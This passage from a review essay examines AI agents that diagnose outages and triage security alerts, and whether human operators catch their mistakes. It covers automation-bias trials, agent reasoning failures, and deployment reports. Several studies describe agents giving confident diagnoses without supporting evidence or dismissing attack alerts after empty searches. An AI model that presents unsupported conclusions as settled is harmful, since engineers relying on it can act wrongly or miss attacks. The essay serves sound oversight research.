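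All 75 unsupported answers came from cases with an explicit error, such as a failed build whose message named the faulty column. When the data was wrong but produced no error, all 105 correct answers had enough support. Agents therefore seem to skip the investigation when the error message already suggests an answer. This is often efficient, but it could mislead an agent in the shop example, where the checkout service's error message would point to checkout.

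Researchers can also train models to investigate. When *DataTrace* rewarded a model for correct answers with good evidence, the share of its correct answers that were unsupported fell from 16.3% to 5.4%, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. But a model trained this way might learn to open the right tables without using their contents.

### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

Riddell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo studied how agents interpret evidence. They made 48,000 runs with six openly available models, which took 228 days of computing time. In each run, the model had to name three suspects in ranked order. The researchers read 30 outputs to draft a list of reasoning failures, then revised it in seven rounds, reading 20 new outputs in each. The final list has 16 kinds of failure, including invented evidence and arithmetic mistakes.

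The 48,000 investigations were too many to read by hand, so the researchers used GPT-5 to look for these failures in a sample of 3,073. Two of the researchers independently checked 30 of its judgements and report an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, but those 30 investigations are only about 1% of the sample and may include few or no examples of the rarer failures.

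Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis. On the Tuesday when a faulty checkout release slowed the shop's database, they might look like this:

- **Anchoring:** the agent settles on the database at the start and never considers the release.
- **Stalling:** it writes the same plan again and again without making progress.
- **Arbitrary choice of evidence:** it picks a few alerts to explain and ignores others that matter at least as much.
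- **Failure to update:** it finds that the database's disk is healthy but goes on blaming the disk.

Runs with any one of these failures were correct less often than runs without it, by at least 15 percentage points and at least 45% in relative terms.

These associations don't prove that anchoring causes wrong answers, because a confusing incident could make an agent both stick to its first idea and get the answer wrong. Runs that relied on weak evidence were correct slightly more often, apparently because a run counts as correct if any of its three suspects is right, and the weak evidence may concern one of the other suspects.

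In their one real intervention, Riddell and colleagues withheld some of the alerts. Without alerts from metrics, the models usually located the fault 7 to 15 percentage points less often. Without those from logs, they were worse at naming the type of fault. But removing the alerts from distributed traces often helped, raising the share of fully correct diagnoses by up to about 7 points and the share of valid paths from cause to symptom by up to 28. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and they drew the models' attention to which service calls which, so the models overlooked other links, such as which machine hosts a service. Giving an agent more telemetry can therefore make its diagnosis worse.

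The study is limited because its models are small or old, every incident has a single fault, and accuracy was low throughout. The best model included the right component and fault type among its three suspects in 36% of runs on one system and 9% on the other.

Stronger models make some of the same mistakes. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, analysed 5,000 investigations of 500 incidents. With the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the faulty service in 90.0% of cases and Qwen3.5-Plus in 79.2%. The researchers also compared each agent's account of how the fault spread with a path they had checked by hand, using a score that reaches 1 when every link matches. In the runs that found the right service, the two models scored almost the same, 0.67 for Sonnet and 0.66 for Qwen.

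Two of the researchers then examined all 154 of these models' wrong diagnoses.

| Mistake | Share of Sonnet's 50 failures | Share of Qwen's 104 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Confused the calling service with the one it called | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Claimed that one service affected another without testing the link | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Took missing or flat data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
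| Did not compare the data with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |

The table covers only failed runs, and successful runs may contain some of the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues also added checks against these mistakes to several agents, and accuracy rose in every configuration they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. That improvement is stronger evidence that the mistakes matter than a count of failures.

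### Security alerts dismissed after an empty search

Treating missing data as a sign of health is especially dangerous in a security centre, because a dismissed alert may never get a second look. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH to study how agents decide which alerts to dismiss. It replays four days of recorded telemetry that include a multi-stage attack. An agent starts with one alert, chooses what else to search for, and then dismisses the alert or passes it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belong to the attack.

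The researchers tried five common ways of organising an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, an old model. The simplest allowed up to three searches and a single pass. Others searched step by step, took a majority vote of three investigations, or reviewed their own decision. The simplest did best, but every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when no search returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. If an attacker tries passwords on the shop's login service from many addresses, an agent that searches for other activity from one of them may find nothing, and would be wrong to conclude that the alert is harmless. Attacks that leave few records may also be harder to recognise, so the empty searches may not explain the whole difference.

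*Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent for large-scale infrastructure, distinguishes evidence that a symptom is absent from a timeout, a refused request or a search of the wrong hour. A reviewer who sees only "no suspicious activity found" can't tell whether one of these occurred or a proper search found nothing. SuperDRI retries any query that returns nothing, so it can discard a valid empty result.

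Asking the agent to check its own work left more of its decisions wrong. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. Another, in which the agent wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong. In the first form, most changes were made without any new records, so the agent was mainly rereading the same evidence and reaching a different decision.

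Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. A strategist agent chooses the searches, and an ordinary program runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The strategist then commits to a decision and cites its evidence. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the strategist's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third agent judges the dispute and can order another round. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or its search was sufficiently complete. Every step goes into a record that the agents can add to but not overwrite.

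AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, which is hardly excessive given that 18.0% belonged to an attack. The other approaches sent 8.5% to 14.0%. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for the simplest approach.

The drop in missed attacks probably comes mostly from the strategist's instructions to treat an empty search as an open question, rather than from the debate between the agents. In the researchers' own test on a sample of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, the strategist alone caught 50 attacks and raised five false alarms. The full system, which adds a second and third agent, also caught 50 and raised only one false alarm, but it used more than five times as much text.

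The attack alerts are also less varied than their number suggests. All but five came from noisy scans of a website for hidden directories or known weaknesses. Of those five, AIDA missed all three from another kind of scan and one of the two from an intruder gaining higher privileges, the kind an analyst would least want to miss. On a second recording with different attacks, it missed only one attack alert in a sample of 337 alerts. Its results depend heavily on the model. AIDA did about as well with the small Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught fewer than 10% of the attack alerts.

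### Extracting the evidence with ordinary code

A diagnostic agent normally decides both which data to examine and what the data means. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs. Ordinary code searches the telemetry and reduces it to a few "evidence cards", and a language model reasons from the cards. Each card lists a component, one of its resources (such as its processor), the time the trouble began, the supporting readings and some possible reasons. The model can get more detail through a fixed set of read-only tools, but it can't run its own programs on the raw data.

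One example from OpenRCA covers 04:00 to 04:30. The code produces six cards, which cover two databases with brief spikes in connections, two slow containers, and two machines with busy processors. The model rules out the databases because their spikes came at about 04:02, while users were affected only from 04:19. One of the containers has been unusually busy since 04:19 and is 3.9 times slower than normal. The machine it runs on is busy too, but another container there is healthy, which would be unlikely if the whole machine were at fault. The model therefore correctly identifies the processor load in that one container as the cause. An engineer can check every step against the cards.

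*EviRCA* solved 40.6% of the OpenRCA cases with one model and 43.9% with another, while the benchmark's own methods solved at most 15.2% with the same models. OpenRCA's own agent used 15 to 26 times as much text as *EviRCA*. *EviRCA*'s best result is slightly higher than RCAFlow's, but it came from a newer model.

The code produces the same cards every time it processes the same data, so an auditor can rerun it and see exactly what information the model received. The only opaque step left is the model's choice among a few suspects, which is still difficult. Among failed cases with a single fault, the true component was missing from the cards in only 22.5%. In 35%, the model chose a component further downstream whose symptoms looked worse, and in 21% it gave the wrong reason. When one of the two models failed a case, the other usually failed it too, so the available evidence is probably ambiguous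 in many of these cases.

A model can't find a fault that the code leaves out of the cards. In OpenRCA's Market dataset, the faulty component was absent from the cards in 89.6% of the failed cases with a network fault. For the shop on Tuesday, cards made without the release record would have the same kind of gap. At least an engineer could find this gap by reading the code and then add the missing source.

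### Is a correct answer enough?

During an outage, an operator may reasonably care only whether the diagnosis is right. If the agent correctly attributes the outage to a full disk, customers can pay again, and it doesn't matter to them that the agent guessed.

This argument works for some actions. Suppose restarting one copy of the checkout service takes 30 seconds and loses no orders, and the engineer can see within a minute whether it helped. An agent that is right two times out of three is useful here, because a wrong answer wastes about a minute. The restart is a quick test of the suggestion, though it can mislead if the service recovers only briefly.

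The argument fails when a mistake has serious consequences, because nobody knows when approving an answer whether it is correct. *Diviner* points out that an unresolved investigation leaves the engineer looking for the cause, while one that ends in a plausible but unsupported answer can send the engineer in the wrong direction. The state of the evidence can help a reviewer tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. GPT-5's results on OnlineBoutique, scaled to 1,000 cases and rounded, show how much it helps.

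| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence complete | 350 | 40 |
| Evidence incomplete | 330 | 280 |

About 90% of the diagnoses were correct when the evidence was complete, compared with 54% when it was not. An operator who saw only the answers could not have told which diagnoses had complete evidence, and would have had to treat all 1,000 alike.

The table overstates what a reviewer could achieve in practice. Easy faults are more likely to produce both complete evidence and a correct answer, which accounts for some of the difference. The benchmark also measures completeness against the true cause, which a reviewer doesn't know during an incident. The reviewer can only check whether the agent collected the evidence that its proposed cause would require, but this is still worthwhile. For example, an agent that claims a label mismatch should be able to show both sets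 of labels, and if they match, the claim is wrong.

A model's tone is a poor substitute for auditing its investigation. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models correlations too weak to establish a cause. The models held back from a causal claim in at least 91.7% of their answers to academic questions, but in at most 18.3% of their answers to requests for practical advice. The scenarios were about companies adopting AI, not outages, but on-call engineers also ask for practical advice.

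A short request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71.4% of cases. This doesn't show that an operator can fix the problem by asking twice, because the right answer in all of Okumura's scenarios was to withhold judgement, so a model that became cautious whenever questioned would score perfectly. In the security study, agents that reviewed their own decisions spoiled far more of them than they corrected.

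*JustDiag!* (2026) argues that in high-stakes operations an agent should show its evidence, the alternatives it considered and any contradictions that remain. It should also show whether it stopped because it had resolved the case or because it could get no further. On the shop's two similar evenings, an agent that looks only at the slow database will blame its disk both times, though the disk is at fault only on Monday. The action record looks much the same on both evenings and contains no query about recent releases or the disk's hardware. An engineer who read it on Monday would have good reason to ask for both checks before approving a failover, even though the diagnosis was correct.

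## Experiments with human operators

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow automated advice and to miss what it does not flag. An engineer who reads an agent's action record can ask for missing checks before approving a fix, but a tired engineer with six other alerts open may just press "approve".

Relying on the agent without checking its work leads to two kinds of mistake. If the agent wrongly identifies the checkout service as the cause of a problem and the engineer restarts it, the engineer makes an error of commission. If the agent files an attack on the login service under "database" and the engineer never looks at the login alert, the engineer makes an error of omission. Most on-call engineers have a lot to think about during an outage, and Okumura cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that people in that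 position are especially likely to skip their own checks.

To find out how often people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers have to give them some wrong advice. Few experiments in operations have done this.

### Phishing emails that an AI had cleared

The closest test comes from security. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product with 167 professional security analysts. The product sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Most reported emails are harmless.

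Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email, with the suspicious emails first. A third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two for each analyst: an attack marked as harmless and a harmless email marked as malicious, each with a plausible justification. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 80% of the "malicious" ones and about 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct.

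Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had marked as harmless, while analysts without the AI missed 17%. The order of the emails may explain some of this increase in errors of omission, because the emails marked as harmless always came after the suspicious ones.

For harmless emails marked as malicious, the two groups were wrong 54% and 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious" without scrutiny. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly plus or minus 19 percentage points. The data are therefore also compatible with a sizeable rise in errors of commission.

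Reviewers can also do harm by overruling correct advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching in which people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone. Bono's figures show both sides of this. In the trial, 19 of every 20 emails marked as harmless were harmless and one was a planted attack. The table gives the average number of mistakes per 20 such emails, calculated from Bono's percentages.

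| Who decides | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0 | 1 |
| Analysts who see its verdict | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| Analysts without AI | 6.7 | 0.17 |

Analysts who saw the AI's verdict made about three times as many mistakes as the AI alone, but they missed fewer than half as many attacks. The best choice depends on how much harm a missed attack does. If it does less harm than about five false alarms, the AI should decide alone. If it does as much harm as 5 to 14 false alarms, analysts should review the AI's verdicts. If it does more harm than that, analysts should judge the emails without seeing the verdicts. These thresholds leave out the cost of the analysts' time.

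Microsoft's product closes emails it classifies as harmless without human review. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. Automatic closing also saves a lot of time and accounts for most of the trial's headline result, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. But analysts who saw the verdicts caught 54% of the planted attacks, all of which automatic closing would have let through.

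*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) examines how a security tool should present its confidence to analysts. Its results come only from simulation. The paper describes a study with 40 people, in places as if participants had already been recruited, but leaves the study to future work.

The simulation replaces the analyst with a fixed rule. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is to escalate any alert with at least a 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, chance of being an attack. For one detector, correcting the scores for overconfidence and replacing a 70% threshold with this rule cut missed attacks from 27,509 to 77 but raised false alarms from 7,681 to 18,007. These results assume that the analyst always follows the rule, but a real analyst who has just dismissed forty false alarms might not escalate the next alert with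 a 9% chance of being an attack.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Experiments with people have a longer history in industrial control rooms, though the participants are often students. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The participants ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 different alarms. The researchers divided them into four groups, each with more support than the one before.

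| Group | Alarms ranked by urgency | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

After an hour of training, participants worked through three faults. In the easiest, a pressure controller on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the next, the valve itself failed, and they had to switch to a backup supply. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed and the reactor could overheat. Participants had to phone a supervisor, who told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm. None of them focused only on that alarm, because so many others were going off.

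Ranking the alarms made a big difference without any AI. People in group 1 reacted more slowly than the others and found the critical alarm by trial and error. Some chose the wrong procedure first.

Participants didn't always use the AI's advice. Several in group 4 didn't notice a suggestion at first, and others skipped crucial steps while following one. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. When the procedures and the AI seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI. This is the opposite of automation bias, and could be just as harmful if the AI is right.

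*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants with and without the AI. The AI based its advice on a diagram of causes and effects drawn up by experts and a program that had learned by trial and error which valve settings work. On average, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster, kept closer to the correct settings, faced fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups.

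The findings on situational awareness, meaning how well operators understand what is happening and what will happen next, are inconsistent. According to the abstract, the AI increased it, but according to the introduction it may fall, and in the results the group with the AI scored lower. Among participants with the AI, those who accepted more of its suggestions tended to have higher awareness, but this may only be because attentive participants were more likely both to accept suggestions and to understand the situation.

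Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for bodily signs of effort and stress in 41 people. Pupils, which widen with mental effort, were about 8% smaller in the group with the AI. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. All three papers draw on the same experiment, so they don't confirm one another independently.

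Less effort is good if it leaves operators free to check the advice, but bad if it means they have stopped thinking about the plant. The experiment can't show which happened, because Abbas and colleagues designed it so that the AI's suggested settings were practically optimal. Operators who understand less of what is going on can still do well when the advice is good. The danger comes when the advice is wrong, which no operator in this experiment faced.

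### Earlier alarms and faster answers

Support can also speed people up without making them more accurate. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested Early Warning, a program that predicts alarms before they go off but doesn't suggest a cause. Sixty-one chemical engineering students watched a simulated refinery unit that separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Each diagnosed some faults with the predictions and some without, choosing from a list of six. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer in the right part of the unit earned half a point.

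The predictions came about 28 seconds before the alarms, on average. Participants took 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis with the predictions, compared with 144 seconds without them. Their average scores were 0.648 and 0.701 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than three quarters of participants nevertheless found the predictions helpful.

The lowest-scoring students did worse with the predictions, falling from 0.46 to 0.29, while the best students scored 0.94 either way. The way Adhitya and colleagues formed the groups makes it hard to judge whether early warnings harm only weak operators. A student needed at least 3.5 of 4 points to count as a high scorer, so nobody in that group could have done badly in either condition.

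With the predictions, low scorers looked at less information, and mainly at the variables that had set off alarms. They made an average of 3.8 mouse clicks per task instead of 5.75, and more of their clicks were on those variables. Diagnostic agents make a similar mistake when they settle on the first plausible anomaly.

### When rejecting advice takes effort

An engineer can approve a diagnosis with one click, but rejecting it usually means starting another investigation. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild version of this imbalance in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers, not an AI, had written the figures, and four of the seven that counted towards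 the results were wrong.

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type corrected fewer of the AI's errors, as the researchers had predicted. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, correct or not.

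Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This comparison covers only the participants who had answered an earlier survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

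The percentages don't carry over to operations. The participants were paid online workers who spent about a minute on each table, had little at stake and needed no special knowledge. An on-call engineer knows the system and has to deal with the consequences. Two of the patterns probably carry over, at least in direction. Rejecting a diagnosis at 3 a.m. takes far more effort than typing a number, so the reluctance could be stronger. An engineer will also notice a misspelt server name more easily than a symptom presented as the cause, because recognising the second error requires knowing how the services depend on one another.

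Expertise appears to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers or gave experts an unfamiliar task. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. Bono's trial is an important exception, because it found a strong effect in professional analysts doing a familiar task.

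### When explanations help people catch mistakes

The evidence is mixed on whether operators are better at spotting a bad diagnosis when they see the reasons for it. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong, according to a summary in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). The explanations didn't improve accuracy more than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues report in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) that explanations did help.

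*Trusting the Tool* (2026), whose own experiments are on language models rather than people, cites research that may reconcile these results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An engineer can confirm an explanation like "The disk is full, and here is the reading" with one query. But a well-written paragraph about load spreading from the database to checkout may be harder to check than the telemetry itself, and it makes the diagnosis sound more likely to be right without making a mistake easier to find.

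*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style. One style, the counterfactual explanation, describes what would change the AI's verdict. For example, the alert would have a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats.

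| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

People read the sentences quickly, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took longer and felt like more work, but they gave people something to test. Each percentage rests on 96 decisions, so the gap between the written reasoning and the counterfactuals is only about seven decisions. The experiment had no group without explanations, and the results don't separate out the alerts the AI got wrong. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also advises caution.

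An operator may benefit more from knowing where a system tends to fail than from an explanation of each answer. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people controlled a changing process with an AI's help. The researchers told some participants about a specific weakness of the AI, and these participants did better than the others, particularly when the AI made a mistake. Knowing about the weakness did not lower their trust once they had used the system. The second experiment was more demanding and added a group without any AI, which did worse than the groups with AI support.

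This is encouraging because such a warning doesn't require anyone to understand the model's reasoning. The shop's engineers could learn that their agent rarely checks for new releases, and would then know to look for one themselves on the Tuesday of the faulty checkout release. But somebody has to discover the weakness first. A warning about releases doesn't help with a fault that exposes a different weakness, and it might even distract the engineers from it.

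Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In the shop, the engineer would write down a suspected cause before opening the agent's diagnosis, and would look more closely if the two disagreed. This takes time, and engineers may resent having to guess while customers can't pay.

### The missing trial with on-call engineers

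No published trial appears to have given on-call engineers wrong AI diagnoses and counted how many they caught. This is a serious gap because companies rely on these engineers to approve what diagnostic agents propose. *JustDiag!* warns that too much trust in such tools could spread incorrect diagnoses.

Researchers have studied other questions with on-call engineers. *ARGUS* (2026) includes interviews with six engineers about how useful they found an agent. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2025), D'Antonio and Xie followed eight engineers at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks and 232 incidents. Their agent read the team's written procedures and posted a first assessment on each ticket, typically within 36 seconds. The researchers tracked how long tickets took to resolve, but they had no comparison group and planted no errors. The weekly average for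 automatic alerts ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days, so any effect of the agent would have been hard to see anyway.

A better trial could follow the design of an emergency medicine study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which simulated an AI that gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. The researchers chose borderline cases for the incorrect recommendations so that the mistakes would look realistic. They needed enough errors to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system.

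A trial for on-call engineers could replay recorded telemetry from the shop's two similar evenings. Some engineers would work alone, and others would have an agent that diagnoses a database disk fault both times. Researchers would count how many approve a failover on Tuesday, when the disk is healthy, and how many reject it on Monday, when the diagnosis is right. They would need both counts because an engineer who rejects every proposal would catch every error but also reject the correct diagnoses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* makes the general point that a test should measure both whether people catch an AI's errors and whether they leave its correct answers alone.

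With one planted error per engineer, such a trial would need about 37 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the rise in missed attacks in Bono's trial. That is far more than the six or eight engineers in the existing studies, and detecting a smaller effect would take many more.

### Losing the skill to check

To catch a wrong diagnosis, an engineer must know how to diagnose incidents, which takes practice. The eight engineers in D'Antonio and Xie's study handled an average of 29 incidents each in 17 weeks. If an agent had resolved 90% of them without help, each engineer would have been left with about three, probably the hardest ones. Newcomers would have had few easy incidents to learn from.

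There is little direct evidence on operators, but experiments on other tasks give some reason for concern. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports a study in which 160 people made decisions with an AI that explained its advice. When the advice was correct but the explanation was wrong, people picked up the flawed reasoning and later did worse at the task without the AI. Similarly, an agent could correctly report a full disk but give an on-call engineer a false account of how the failure spread. The shop would recover, but the engineer would take a mistaken idea of the system into the next incident.

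People may not notice that they are learning less. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which fluent help from a language model made people feel they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which working with an AI improved people's immediate results but left them more bored and less motivated when they worked alone again.

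Testing whether people lose skill while working with an AI requires having them work without it afterwards. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) used this design with 78 experienced video annotators. Two groups worked with an AI while a third did not, and then everyone worked without it. An operations team could do something similar by recording its engineers' diagnoses before introducing an agent, then switching the agent off for a few practice incidents each quarter and comparing the new diagnoses with the earlier ones.

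## Reports from deployed systems and from their failures

Without controlled trials of on-call engineers, most public evidence about diagnostic agents in daily use comes from the companies that run or sell them. Evidence about the agents' failures comes mostly from journalists, who often rely on leaked documents.

### An agent that reads and an engineer who decides

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning because a language model behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, was stalling halfway through its responses. An agent picked up the ticket and, within 13 minutes and 35 seconds of the alarm, posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read the post and replied with one sentence.

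The agent narrowed the possible causes to two, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. This was very useful at that hour, though the engineer still had to decide whether to escalate the problem or have the bug fixed.

A separate program watches the ticket queue and starts a new agent session for each ticket. The agent sees an index of 107 written playbooks and opens only the one that fits, because the full set would take up too much of the text it can read at once. When a judgement is unclear, the system asks models from three different companies and collects more evidence if they disagree. This should catch some mistakes that only one model makes, but not those caused by misleading telemetry.

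A week earlier, an alarm on another new model had looked like a general capacity shortage. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the service's isolated sections. Uneven quotas were the explanation left after the others were ruled out, and checking them exposed a bug in a system that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu concedes that an engineer could have done all this, but not during an incident on a weekend night, across dozens of accounts.

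The team still gives the agent read-only access to the AWS accounts it investigates. The on-call engineer makes the final judgement, and engineers review the new playbooks the agent drafts. Each claim the agent posts links to the query behind it, so the engineer can check the claim without repeating the investigation.

Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, but this percentage is a poor measure of risk because a single command could delete a database. The agent's read-only access protects the production accounts.

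When an engineer corrects the agent, the correction goes into every later session. The team has stored hundreds of corrections, compared with thousands of completed runs. These counts don't give an error rate, because the team stores each correction only once and some uncorrected runs may have gone unchecked. The software that collects the corrections once wrongly accepted whatever text was pending, and text added by mistake can affect every later investigation.

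### Fast searches and mistaken causes

Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep the Claude models running, gave a more mixed account in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in 2026. He now asks Claude about an incident before he opens his own dashboards. But he doesn't think Claude can handle incidents alone, and he points out that Anthropic is still hiring people to respond to them.

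His best example comes from New Year's Eve, when some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with internal errors. Claude searched an hour's worth of errors within seconds and traced them to the code that processes images. It then read some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them, and all had started that evening. When Claude looked at new accounts, it found roughly 4,000 from the same period that used the same email provider. About 3,800 of them had not yet sent any requests.

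Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed the errors as a software bug and not called in the account abuse team.

His main example of failure involves a KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves a language model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new word. If the servers lose this store, they have to process a great many prompts again. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together. Claude concludes from this that demand has risen and Anthropic needs more servers. But more servers would not fix the cache, and the extra load is a result of the failure, just as retries in the shop add load that somebody could mistake for a rush of customers.

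Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. When he explains it in the instructions Claude reads before each investigation, Claude recognises a lost cache but still confuses correlation with causation in other situations. Gopal and Krishnan found a similar limit on OpenRCA, where written rules helped with common faults but not rare ones. Palcuie also warns that new colleagues tend to believe the capacity explanation at once, because they haven't seen this failure before.

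Claude also drafts incident reviews. Palcuie finds the drafts readable and convincing but too quick to attribute an incident to one cause. The model lacks context, such as why a team never tested its backup database. Palcuie has seen unchecked reviews circulate and make the company's incident record less accurate. His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and a review becomes official only when people have dealt with every to-do. The to-dos don't catch mistakes that Claude makes with confidence.

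These are one engineer's impressions, without a count of right and wrong diagnoses, but he works for the company that makes the model and has little reason to exaggerate its faults. Newer models may do better. In *Claude on call*, a later Anthropic post, an engineer describes Claude as the first responder when software builds and tests fail. When about 44 tests on a new service stopped running, Claude traced the problem to a feature that somebody had switched on that morning. Such an agent is safer to use on tests than on a live service, because misdiagnosing a test failure doesn't directly cut off customers.

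### What security practitioners will delegate

Many people in security centres also don't trust language models to make a full diagnosis. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Participants valued language models for repetitive work, such as writing reports and summarising threat information. Most rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents, because the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation. They blamed this less on the models than on their own security centres, which they thought weren't ready to use them.

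Security analysts have long complained about false alarms, but as they hand more work to language models, they worry more about real attacks that people miss by relying too much on the model. Bono's trial supports this concern, since analysts there missed far more of the attacks that the AI had marked as harmless. But the interviewers asked every participant to assess over-reliance as one of five risks, so some of the concern may reflect the questions.

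Thurner and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, telling them the study was about language models. They turned away three people who had never used one. The sample therefore probably leans towards people interested in the technology, which makes their reluctance more striking. Within the sample, four of the six managers used language models daily, but none of the seven analysts did.

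The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of these opinions are about models that are now very old. One finding that may last longer is that participants were keen to adopt language models despite their doubts, because competitive pressure left them few alternatives. If that is common, widespread use of these tools by companies is weak evidence that the tools work.

### Why one fast diagnosis can't establish a speed-up

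*A tale of two incident responses* (2026), by an engineer at the monitoring company Grafana Labs, describes an incident that the company's AI assistant and its on-call team investigated at the same time. The company reports that the assistant found the cause in 8 minutes and the team found it in 28. The cause was a database query that another AI had written. The query had passed the tests and a thorough review, then overwhelmed the production database.

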